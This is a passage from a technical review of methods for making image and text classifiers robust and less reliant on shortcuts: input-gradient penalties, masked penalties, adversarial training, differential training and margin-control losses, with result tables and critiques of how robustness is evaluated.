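The input gradients of the penalised networks looked smoother and easier to read, although Ross and Doshi-Velez make no quantitative claim about this. They also asked 11 people to classify digits altered by attacks. On MNIST, people identified the altered image as the attacker's target digit in 16.4 per cent of cases when the attack was generated against a penalised network, and in 2.0 per cent when it was generated against an ordinary one. On SVHN, the figures were 46.3 and 40.0 per cent. Attacks on penalised networks apparently had to change the digit visibly, but the study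 was small.

### ImageNet

For several years gradient penalties did much worse than adversarial training on large photographs. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, closed most of that gap. They minimised

$$0.8\,L+1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1,$$

with $\epsilon=4/255$ and $\sigma=0.225$, the standard deviation used to rescale pixel values. The network was a Swin Transformer, a kind of transformer for images, which they started from weights already trained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three limits on the change to each pixel.

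| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 2.5 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 3.9 |

The penalised network reached 92 per cent of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in 63 per cent of the time, without training on attacked images. The gap between the two methods was smaller for attacks of 1/255 and 2/255, but this may overstate the penalty's benefit, because the adversarial training used attacks of 4/255. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48 per cent but lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 points.

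Much of the improvement over earlier attempts came from the activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLU units in a ResNet-50 with two smooth alternatives, GeLU and SiLU, and trained each version both ways.

| Activation | Robust accuracy, gradient penalty | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6.82% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 30.00% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 30.58% | 33.40% |

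For a single hidden ReLU unit, $f(x)=u\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)$, the input gradient is $uw$ while the unit is active, whatever the value of $b$. Lowering $b$ could switch the unit off and remove the slope, but the penalty's derivative with respect to $b$ is zero, so it does not move $b$ during gradient descent. With a smooth activation $\varphi$, the slope is $u\,w\,\varphi'(wx+b)$, which changes gradually with $b$. In a test with one penalty strength, the ReLU network's accuracy fell to 16.94 per cent even without an attack, though a weaker penalty might suit ReLU networks better. Adaptive optimisers and a small initial learning rate also mattered, because the gradient norm changes drastically early in training.

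Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried penalising the direction of the gradient instead of its size. They rewarded the network for class gradients that line up with the edges in the image, and this reward alone gave a robust accuracy of 35.02 per cent.

In 2026, researchers still usually use adversarial training to make networks robust. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four ImageNet networks trained this way at 4/255, and compares them with others from the top of a public ranking from February 2025. The large Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L networks were near the top of that ranking. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues list an adversarially trained Swin-L at 59.56 per cent, so about 60 per cent is a reasonable benchmark for established models, though newer ones may exceed it. Swin-L is larger than the network they trained with the gradient penalty, so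 the 8-point difference between the two overstates the advantage of adversarial training.

### When a flat gradient hides a weakness

The penalty acts only at the training examples, so a network can satisfy it by being flat there and steep a short distance away. Suppose an output is 1 for every $x$ above 0.95 and drops to $-1$ just below. At $x=1$ the gradient is zero, yet a change of 0.1 reverses the prediction. An attack that follows the gradient from $x=1$ therefore fails, and the network looks robust. Such attacks may have failed for the same reason on the long-trained CIFAR-10 networks in the second section.

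High confidence can also make a network look more robust than it is. Ross and Doshi-Velez tested defensive distillation, in which a second network learns from the first one's probabilities. They divided the scores by 50 before the softmax during training but not during evaluation, which made the scores 50 times larger and the gradient of the loss vanish. As a result, the fast gradient sign method returned most MNIST images unchanged. The apparent robustness disappeared when they used perturbations made for other networks.

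Something similar happened in the ImageNet measurements, where a repeated-step gradient attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 failed on 25 of 10,000 images (0.25 per cent). The gradient of the loss had an average L1 norm of 0.030 on those images, compared with 3,021 on the images where the attack succeeded. AutoAttack, a stronger attack, reduced the network's accuracy to zero, so those 25 images were vulnerable too.

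AutoAttack combines several attacks and counts a prediction as robust only if all of them fail. Some follow gradients of different loss functions, which helps when the network's high confidence makes the usual loss flat. Another uses only the network's outputs, so it can still work when the gradient vanishes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable test. RobustBench, the public ranking, also invites attacks designed for a particular defence, especially when AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate of robustness.

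The gradient penalty's 51.58 per cent is accuracy under AutoAttack, so it is much stronger evidence than the 2017 results. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also checked that accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as they allowed larger changes to the input. If accuracy had levelled off above zero, the attack would probably have been failing. These checks make a hidden weakness unlikely but don't rule one out.

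### Penalising only the marked inputs

A penalty on the whole gradient lowers the response to wanted inputs too. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, avoid this by asking people to mark the irrelevant parts of each example. With $m_{ij}=1$ if input $j$ is irrelevant in example $i$ and 0 otherwise, they add

$$\lambda\sum_i\sum_j\Big(m_{ij}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\sum_k\log p_k(x^{(i)})\Big)^2$$

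to the loss, where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. They also add ordinary weight decay. Marking every input gives a penalty on the whole gradient again, and *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) develops both versions.

In the extended running example, a scanner artefact $n$ has a trained weight of 0.5. Marking $n$ and penalising its squared weight reduces that weight to $0.5/(1+\lambda)$ and leaves the weight on $x_1$ at 1. The penalty can remove a shortcut that sparsity and ridge penalties only shrink, because the marks add information that is not in the training data.

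Ross and colleagues tested the method on Decoy MNIST, which has a grey square in a randomly chosen corner of each digit image. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6 per cent accuracy in training and 55 per cent in testing. Training with the squares marked as irrelevant raised test accuracy to about 96 per cent, the same as the network achieves on normal MNIST. Only the training images need marks, so nobody has to find and erase the squares in new images.

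Choosing the penalty strength $\lambda$ by validation accuracy could lead to using no penalty at all, because validation images usually contain the same shortcut as the training images. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ until the penalty and the prediction loss are of similar size, and found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

The main drawback is that people have to mark which inputs are irrelevant. On small artificial images with two equally good rules, switching the network from one rule to the other required marks on about 1,000 examples, or 5 per cent of the data. Fifty examples were enough when every training batch included some of them. Ross and colleagues also describe a version without human marks. They train a network, mark the inputs with the largest gradients, and train another network that has to rely on other inputs. One repetition was enough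 on Decoy MNIST, but a person still has to judge which of the resulting networks uses the right inputs.

### Keeping the marked gradient small nearby

The masked penalty shares the weakness of the full one, since the gradient can be small at an example and large close by. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest masked gradient within a region around each example. Their objective, which they call R4, is

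$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\|_2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so only marked inputs move. If the masked gradient is at most $\delta$ throughout the region, then changing the marked inputs by a total length of at most $\epsilon$ can move the output by at most $\delta\epsilon$. Ghitu and colleagues give a slightly larger bound, but their proof assumes that a small gradient implies small second derivatives, which isn't true in general.

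Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for large networks, so the paper offers three approximations. Rand-R4 samples random changes and keeps the worst, while Adv-R4 follows gradients to search for a bad change. Cert-R4 passes intervals instead of numbers through the network to compute an upper limit on the maximum. The table gives percentage accuracy on the worst-performing group of test examples. Decoy DERM adds coloured patches to skin images. ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions, and many of those showing benign lesions also show coloured patches. The last column is for images of plant leaves.

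| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | ISIC | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.4 | 48.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Masked penalty of 2017 | 85.4 | 68.3 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9 | 69.5 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5 | 70.5 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 82.3 |

Every version beat the 2017 penalty on all four datasets, though for some methods, results on the plant images varied by more than 20 points between runs. Cert-R4 was usually best, but its accuracy dropped quickly when the researchers changed the network's size. The approximations also differ from the objective. As the paper describes them, all three measure how much the gradient changes within the region, not how large it is. The gradient of a linear model never changes, so penalizing that change alone would leave the weight on a shortcut at 0.5.

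Marking 20 per cent of the training examples was enough for R4 to work well. Incorrect marks mattered more than missing marks. Marks that were too large did the most damage because they also suppressed the response to relevant inputs, while marks that were too small had little effect.

The same experiments suggest that much of the benefit of earlier methods may have come from weight decay rather than the marks. On Decoy MNIST, the accuracy of these methods barely depended on how many examples had marks, but fell quickly when the researchers changed the strength of weight decay. Cert-R4 used no weight decay on this dataset and lost its advantage only when no examples had marks.

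### Sensitivity that moves to unmarked inputs

Suppressing one shortcut can increase reliance on another. Suppose the scanner artefact $n$ in the running example reaches the model through two inputs, each equal to $n$ plus independent noise of variance 0.25. The best weight on each is 0.22. If someone marks only the first input for a penalty strong enough to remove its weight, the best weight on the second rises to 0.40. The total response to the artefact falls only from 0.44 to 0.40.

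*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) reports a similar shift in trained image networks and calls it sensitivity transfer. In the first experiment, a network learned to recognise simple shapes from images in which horizontal position revealed the shape. Sarkar added corrective images and penalised differences in the network's inner features between pairs of images that differed only in horizontal position. This penalty also targets a named nuisance, though it isn't a penalty on the input gradient.

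To measure sensitivity, Sarkar grouped test images by one factor at a time and divided the variance of the loss between groups by the variance within them. A ratio near 1 means the factor has no detectable effect. After the correction, the ratio for horizontal position fell from 2.1 to 1.0, but the ratio for shape size, which the penalty didn't target, rose from 5.8 to 26.3. In a second experiment, on dividing artificial scenes into objects, the ratio for background complexity fell from 89.8 to 9.8, while the ratio for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5.

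Sarkar suggests that the network reuses the capacity it had devoted to the suppressed factor. The ratios don't establish this, because they can rise when the variance within groups falls, even if the factor's effect doesn't change. This could well have happened in the second experiment, where the score for overlap with the correct regions rose from 0.948 to 0.998 out of 1, leaving very little error to divide up. The before-and-after comparison also mixes the effect of the penalty with that of the corrective images. Training on these images without the penalty gave higher accuracy on the shapes, 79.0 per cent compared with 75.1, and a slightly higher score on the scenes.

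## Changing the training loss

Sparsity and gradient penalties add a second term to the prediction loss, while other methods change the prediction loss itself. Adversarial training computes the loss on attacked inputs instead of the original ones. Some methods replace cross-entropy with a loss that doesn't keep falling as margins grow, and others train a network to give a clean input and a noisy copy of it the same internal representation.

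### Training on the worst nearby input

Adversarial training minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x^{(i)}+\delta;\theta),\,y^{(i)}\big),$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute change to any single input. At each step, an attack looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the optimiser then updates the weights to lower the loss on the changed inputs. For deep networks the attack is usually projected gradient descent, which only approximates the maximum.

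In a linear model the maximum has an exact formula. Let $r=y-w\cdot x$ be the model's error on one example. An attack changes it to $r-w\cdot\delta$, and $w\cdot\delta$ can take any value between $-\epsilon\|w\|_1$ and $+\epsilon\|w\|_1$. The worst squared error is therefore $(|r|+\epsilon\|w\|_1)^2$, and its average over the examples is

$$\overline{r^2}+2\epsilon\,\overline{|r|}\,\|w\|_1+\epsilon^2\|w\|_1^2,$$

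where a bar denotes an average. The middle term is an L1 penalty, so adversarial training produces exact zeros for the same reason that an explicit L1 penalty does.

In the running example, the error at the right weights is the label noise, whose average absolute value is 0.8. With $\epsilon=0.05$, the middle term is $0.08\,\|w\|_1$, which corresponds to a soft threshold of 0.04, and the last term raises it to 0.0425. The largest of the 1,000 chance correlations rarely exceeds 0.037, so almost every noise input has a weight of zero at the minimum. The weight on $x_1$ falls to about 0.96, and the excess error is 0.002 instead of 0.11. An attack that changes every input by 0.05 moves the output by about 0.05, compared with 0.59 after standard training.

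The penalty also shrinks the weights on the constant inputs if the attack is allowed to change those inputs, because they are then no longer zero during training and their weights receive gradients. Otherwise, these weights keep their random starting values.

For two classes and cross-entropy, the L1 norm appears inside the loss:

$$\log\big(1+e^{\,\epsilon\|w\|_1-y\,w\cdot x}\big).$$

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, derive this form and use it to study a single training step. They define the strength of input $j$ as $a_j=\mathbb E[y\,x_j]$ and assume that the inputs are independent of each other within each class. For a weight close to zero, the expected change in its absolute value is proportional to

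$$a_j\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)-\epsilon.$$

An irrelevant input has $a_j=0$, so its weight shrinks at a rate set by $\epsilon$. In standard training, $\epsilon$ is zero, so nothing shrinks such a weight in this limit. When $\epsilon$ is above zero, the weight on any input with a strength below $\epsilon$ also shrinks, even if the input is useful. The weak inputs in the model of Tsipras and colleagues have a strength of 0.03, so training against changes of 0.06 removes them. This lowers ordinary accuracy by the same amount as the L1 penalty in the section on sparsity.

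The theorem uses the true strength of each input, but in training it can only be estimated from a sample. With 100 examples, chance correlations are around 0.1, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 would leave many of them in place.

### How the attack limit determines the penalty

In a nonlinear network, a small attack raises the loss by about $\delta\cdot\nabla_xL$, so adversarial training acts approximately like an L1 penalty on the input gradient. A different limit on the attack gives a different penalty.

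Gong, Dou and Farnia, in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, use this to design attacks for a chosen penalty. They charge the attacker a cost $h(\delta)$, and the implied penalty on the gradient $z=\nabla_xL$ is the most that the attacker can gain after paying it:

$$h^\star(z)=\max_\delta\,\big[z\cdot\delta-h(\delta)\big].$$

| What the attacker may do | Implied penalty on the gradient |
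|---|---|
| Change each input by at most $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ times its L1 norm |
| Change each patch of pixels by an L2 norm of at most $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ times the sum of the patches' L2 norms |
| Change each input by $\epsilon_1$ for free, and by more at a quadratic cost | $\epsilon_1$ times its L1 norm plus $\epsilon_2$ times its squared L2 norm |
| Change any input at a quadratic cost that depends on the pixel | A weighted squared L2 norm |

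The second row is the group lasso from the section on sparsity, applied to gradients instead of weights. The approximation gets worse as the attack grows, and for a smooth loss its error is proportional to $\epsilon^2$.

The method in the last row uses human judgments of which pixels should matter. Gong and colleagues used a set of bird photographs with records of where experts had looked. Their attack changed pixels the experts had mostly ignored in the direction that raises the loss, and changed the pixels the experts had looked at most in the direction that lowers it. With the strongest setting, the overlap between the 5 per cent of pixels with the largest gradients and those with the most expert attention rose from 33 to 51 per cent, while accuracy fell from 67.6 to 65.0 per cent.

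### Sparse saliency maps

An explicit L1 penalty on the weights doesn't give deep networks the same sparse maps. Chalasani and colleagues compared the two methods by measuring the sparsity of Integrated Gradients maps with the Gini index, which is higher when attribution is concentrated on fewer inputs. The table shows how each figure changed relative to standard training.

| Dataset and model | Gini index, adversarial | Accuracy, adversarial | Gini index, L1 | Accuracy, L1 |
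|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | +0.06 | −0.8 | +0.004 | −0.4 |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | +0.06 | −4.7 | +0.008 | −3.4 |
| Mushroom table, linear | +0.07 | −1.5 | +0.06 | −2.5 |
| Spambase table, linear | +0.12 | −0.9 | +0.10 | −0.3 |

The two methods are almost equally effective for the linear models, as expected from the derivation above. In the convolutional networks, sparse weights do not necessarily produce sparse maps, because an input's effect is the sum over many paths.

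Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend the theory to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_i\Big[L\big(f(x^{(i)}),y^{(i)}\big)+\Delta_\epsilon\big(x^{(i)}\big)\Big]+\frac\lambda2\sum_k\big(u_k^2+\|w_k\|_2^2\big),$$

where $\Delta_\epsilon(x)$ is the furthest an attack of size $\epsilon$ can push the output towards the wrong class, and the last term is weight decay on the incoming weights $w_k$ and outgoing weight $u_k$ of each hidden unit. For the absolute-error loss this matches adversarial training, but for cross-entropy it is a close variant.

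The theorem lets the number of examples and hidden units grow while $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink at matching rates. The trained networks, or at least a subsequence of them, then converge to a function with the lowest possible expected loss. If several functions achieve that loss, the limit is one that minimises

$$\mathbb E\,\|\nabla_xf(x)\|_1+\alpha\,[f],$$

where $[f]$ measures how large the weights must be to represent $f$, and $\alpha$ is the limit of $\lambda/\epsilon$. For a linear function this is $\|w\|_1+\alpha\|w\|_2$, which favours sparse weights.

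The theorem assumes that the data cover the whole input region. In that case at most one function minimises the expected cross-entropy, so the gradient term can't affect which minimiser is selected. The absolute-error loss can have more than one minimiser wherever both classes are equally likely, and Lunk and colleagues' illustration has a region where the best classifier isn't unique. The theorem also describes only a limit. With one permitted choice, $\epsilon=\lambda=N^{-1/3}$ and as many hidden units as examples, the quantity that must shrink to zero under the theorem's conditions is still about 5 at a million examples.

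The experiments give more direct evidence for ordinary networks. Lunk and colleagues measured gradients in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Adversarial training lowered the average L1 norm of the gradient and increased the share of entries below a fixed threshold, even when $\epsilon$ was small enough to leave accuracy almost unchanged. Shrinking every entry would also put more of them below the threshold, so they also measured Hoyer sparsity, which depends on the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm and not on the gradient's overall size. Hoyer sparsity also rose with $\epsilon$. Neither weight decay nor training against attacks with an L2 limit raised it. The link between attack limits and gradient norms predicts the L2 result, because training with an L2 limit penalises the gradient's L2 norm, which doesn't favour zeros.

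### The costs of adversarial training

Gong and colleagues trained EfficientNets on Imagenette with attacks of increasing size. DiffROAR, from the section on attribution maps, is higher when pixels with large gradients are more useful to a newly trained network.

| Attack size | Accuracy | Gini index | DiffROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 46.5% | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 90.5% | 56.7% | 3.0 |
| 0.05 | 84.1% | 62.0% | 2.1 |
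| 0.10 | 78.9% | 65.5% | 2.0 |

The smallest attack made the maps sparser without lowering accuracy. Larger attacks made them even sparser but lowered accuracy by up to ten points. The DiffROAR score also returned almost to its starting value, so the extra sparsity did not make the maps more faithful.

Adversarial training is also slow because an attack with $k$ gradient steps adds $k$ forward and backward passes to every update. For the ImageNet networks in the previous section, each batch took 3.9 times as long as in standard training.

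Adversarial training can also make a network lose features that would have helped it resist attacks. During long training, robust accuracy on new images often peaks and then falls while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) links this decline, called robust overfitting, to features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help a network tell a car from the eight classes that are neither cars nor trucks, but they also raise the score for "truck". When each label names a single class, a network can lower its training loss further by relying less on wheels and more on features that only cars have.

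They measured shared features in the last layer, where each class score is a sum of feature activations multiplied by weights. For each class, they averaged these products over attacked test images and computed how similar the averages were between classes. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes, the similarity rose until pass 108, when robust accuracy peaked, and was clearly lower by the end. With attacks of only 2/255, robust overfitting was much milder.

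Soft labels reduce the conflict because they can give an image of a car some probability of being a truck. Wei and colleagues cite a rise in robust accuracy from 41 to 48 per cent with labels from a teacher network. With such labels, the similarity between classes stayed about the same from the best point of training to the end. In these measurements, shared features and robust accuracy fall together, but a network also memorises more of its training images over the same period, which could cause both drops.

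### Differential training

Several researchers have blamed cross-entropy itself for adversarial examples. Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, found a fault that involves constant, nonzero inputs. With cross-entropy, long training of a linear classifier leads to the weights $w$ and bias $b$ with the smallest $\|w\|_2^2+b^2$ that give every example a margin of at least 1. Because the bias counts towards this total, spreading a large bias across the weights on constant inputs makes the total smaller than keeping it all in $b$.

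Suppose one input is always 9 in one class and 11 in the other, and four further inputs are always 0.5. The best boundary lies at 10, at a distance of 1 from every example. The classifier needs a total bias of −10. The smallest solution sets the bias itself to −5 and gives each constant input a weight of −2.5, which together supply the other −5. These weights tilt the boundary, so an attacker who can change the constant inputs can cross it by moving an example just 0.2.

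In general, let $\gamma$ be the best possible distance, $B$ the learned bias, and $\Delta_k$ the constant value of the data along unvarying direction $k$. When the outputs of the closest opposing examples differ by 2, the distance after training with cross-entropy is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\gamma^2+B^2\sum_k\Delta_k^2}}.$$

Nar and colleagues suggest that a poor margin is more likely when there are more directions in which the data doesn't vary. But $B$ also gets smaller when more inputs share the bias. With 100 constant inputs instead of four, the distance in the example rises again to 0.46.

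Subtracting each input's mean removes this problem at the input, but the problem can return in a hidden layer because that layer's activations change during training. Nar and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network with 84 features in its last hidden layer. Across the training images, those features varied in only two directions when the network was trained with momentum, while 20 directions held almost all the variance with Adam or batch normalisation.

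Their remedy, differential training, computes the loss on differences between examples of opposite classes, so that constant values cancel. For a linear model with examples $x_i$ from one class and $x'_j$ from the other, gradient descent on

$$\sum_{i,j}\log\!\big(1+e^{-w\cdot(x_i-x'_j)}\big)$$

finds the direction with the largest margin, and one sets the bias afterwards. In nonlinear networks this loss didn't produce a large margin at the input, so they switched to a squared version:

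$$\sum_{i,j}\big(f(x_i)-f(x'_j)-1\big)^2.$$

Averaged over all pairs, the squared version equals $(\bar f-\bar f'-1)^2$ plus the variance of the outputs within each class, where $\bar f$ and $\bar f'$ are the average outputs of the two classes. Minimizing it therefore pushes the gap between the averages toward 1 and the outputs within each class toward the same value, much as minimizing ordinary squared error does.

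Nar and colleagues tested a replacement for cross-entropy loss on the aeroplanes and horses in CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 94.65 per cent, compared with 93.65 per cent for cross-entropy. Projected gradient descent failed to find small adversarial changes for most test images. Accuracy also stayed much higher than with cross-entropy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction.

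Both attacks follow gradients, so they could fail even if the network isn't robust. There seems to be no later test with AutoAttack or on all ten classes. The experiment compared differential training only with cross-entropy. The logarithmic version failed in nonlinear networks, so the benefit may come from the squared error rather than the pairs.

### Losses that favour equal margins

Puli and colleagues blame cross-entropy for a different reason. It keeps falling as the margin grows, which can favour a shortcut plus memorised exceptions over the wanted input (see the section on shortcuts). Their margin-control losses fall until the margin reaches a target and rise beyond it. In the table, $m=yf(x)$ is the margin, $\ell(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$ is the ordinary loss, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

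| Name | Loss |
|---|---|
| σ-damp | $\ell\big(m\,(1-\sigma(m/T))\big)$ |
| σ-stitch | $\ell(m)$ up to $m=u$, then $\ell(2u-m)$ |
| Marg-log | $\ell(m)+\lambda\log(1+f(x)^2)$ |
| Spectral decoupling | $\ell(m)+\lambda f(x)^2$ |

The σ-damp loss is lowest at a margin of about $1.28\,T$. Spectral decoupling with $\lambda=0.1$ is lowest at a margin of about 1.2.

Puli and colleagues tested all four on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments, a set of online comments in which the label "toxic" correlates with mentions of certain groups of people. The next table gives accuracy in the worst group. The first figure in each cell is for settings chosen using the groups in the validation data, and the second is for settings chosen without them. JTT is an older method that trains an ordinary network, then trains again with more weight on the examples that network got wrong.

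| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| JTT | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| Marg-log | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

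Every margin-control loss beat standard training in every column, and none took longer to train. The second figures matter more in practice, because someone who doesn't know about a shortcut can't label the groups it affects. But each figure averages only two runs, and standard training's CelebA result differed by more than nine points between the two.

The theory doesn't fully explain these gains. Equal margins force a linear model to use only the wanted input when there are more examples than weights. The image and text networks have far more weights than examples, so they could also reach equal margins by using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions. Puli and colleagues also trained all of these networks with weight decay, and suggest that equal margins are a better starting point for such penalties than maximum margins.

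### Spectral decoupling

Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed the last of these losses in *Gradient Starvation*, where the penalty on the outputs replaces weight decay. Their analysis follows a number $\alpha_i$ for each example, which sets how strongly that example contributes to the gradient. With weight decay, the equation for each $\alpha_i$ contains those of the other examples, so a strong feature can weaken the training signal for another feature. With a penalty of $\tfrac\lambda2f(x)^2$, the equation becomes

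$$\frac{d\alpha_i}{dt}=\eta\Big(\log\frac{1-\alpha_i}{\alpha_i}-\frac{\alpha_i}{\lambda}\Big),$$

with no other example in it. This equation has the same resting point for every example, where the margin satisfies $\lambda m=1/(1+e^m)$. The theory of gradient starvation thus also leads to equal margins, at least for the very wide networks it covers. Puli and colleagues found that spectral decoupling also works in their linear problem, which violates an assumption of that theory, so equal margins seem to be the more general explanation.

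Their tests on new datasets support the method's benefit against shortcuts, but suggest that the original figures overstated it. The earlier CelebA accuracy for blond men, 83.2 per cent, came from a version that required tuning four settings, a penalty strength and a target output for each of the two classes. On Colored MNIST, the researchers had tuned every method on the test set. In the later CelebA tests, worst-group accuracy was 81.4 per cent when they used group labels to choose the settings and 70.3 per cent when they did not.

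The evidence on adversarial examples is weaker. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under projected gradient descent from 30.1 to 67.7 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 93 per cent. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack rose from 14.3 to 24.9 per cent. The attack could change an image by up to 0.05, or about 13/255 if the limit applies to each pixel. Standard networks usually fall close to zero under strong attacks of that size, so the standard network's 30.1 per cent suggests that this attack was weak. Testing with AutoAttack would show how much of the improvement is real.

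### Independence cross-entropy

Cross-entropy can also leave a network with too little sensitivity. If gradient starvation stops the network from learning a wanted feature, someone can change the visible content of an image without changing the output. Independence cross-entropy, which Jacobsen and colleagues proposed in 2019, addresses this fault. It uses an invertible network, which keeps all the information in the input, and splits the representation into a part $z_s$ that predicts the label and a remainder $z_n$. A second classifier $q$ tries to predict the label from the remainder, and the main network is trained to make it fail:

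$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{q}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid z_s)+\log q(y\mid z_n)\big].$$

With this loss, information that predicts the label can no longer stay in the remainder, whether it comes from a digit's shape or its colour. The loss can therefore add the wanted feature, but it can't distinguish that feature from an unwanted shortcut.

### Matching clean and noisy inputs

Rajput proposes a loss on a network's inner representation $\phi(x)$. Training adds Gaussian noise $\delta$ of variance $\sigma^2$ to each input and minimises

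$$L(x)+L(x+\delta)+\lambda\,\|\phi(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2.$$

The last term is about $\lambda\sigma^2\|J_\phi\|_F^2$ for small noise, as calculated in the first section. The noise must have equal variance in all directions, or the term weights some directions more than others. A cap keeps the matching term below a set fraction of the prediction loss, usually 0.3.

If $\phi$ is the output of a linear model, the matching term is the ridge penalty from the previous section and shrinks useful and useless weights alike. If $\phi$ is an inner layer, the network can also lower the matching term without changing its output, because the encoder can shrink its representation while the decoder scales it back up (see the section on shortcuts). Rajput checked for this and found that the decoder's sensitivity differed by less than 1 per cent between standard training and matching.

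The main experiment trained a small vision transformer from scratch on CIFAR-10. Its layout score divides the average distance between images of the same class by the average distance between class centres, so a lower score means tighter, better separated classes. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that takes the network's sixth-layer output as input.

| Training | Jacobian norm | Layout score, clean images | Layout score, noise of 0.2 | Accuracy, clean images |
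|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.58 | 1.093 | 2.468 | 68.2% |
| Noisy copies, no matching | 13.09 | 1.074 | 1.646 | 78.7% |
| Noisy copies with matching | 8.08 | 0.904 | 1.305 | 79.6% |
| Adversarial training | 2.99 | 1.353 | 1.892 | 67.3% |

Adversarial training gave the smallest Jacobian but the worst layout of clean images. Rajput's explanation is that adversarial training suppresses the response in the attacked direction but can leave the network sensitive in other directions. Rajput concludes that a network can have a small Jacobian and still have poor class geometry, and recommends reporting the layout score alongside accuracy.

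There are good reasons to doubt that the layout score is the better measure. On clean images it doesn't measure sensitivity, because the input doesn't change. With noise of 0.2, adversarial training scores better than standard training, 1.892 against 2.468. However, shrinking the representation lowers the Jacobian norm without making the output any less sensitive, whereas the layout score ignores scale.

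A better layout score also did little for accuracy. Adding the matching term to training on noisy copies improved the score from 1.074 to 0.904, but in a separate corruption test with noise of 0.1, accuracy was 74.2 per cent with matching and 74.4 per cent without it. Most of the practical benefit on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come from training on noisy images. Against a one-step attack of 4/255, accuracy was 45.3 per cent for the network with matching and 44.5 per cent for the standard network.

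Each row of the table comes from a single run, except adversarial training, which had three. Rajput also didn't complete comparisons with explicit Jacobian penalties or stronger forms of adversarial training, so it isn't clear that matching improves on the gradient penalties it resembles.

Results on other tasks depend on whether the noise resembles something the network should ignore. On chest X-rays, matching raised accuracy under the worst image change from 62.5 to 82.5 per cent. In estimating body poses from partly hidden figures, it lowered the score from 43.4 to 35.3. Matching predicted the properties of molecules poorly when the noise was in the atoms' positions, because many of those properties depend on the positions. When the noise was in other features of the atoms, the average error was 22.0, compared with 23.7 for standard training.
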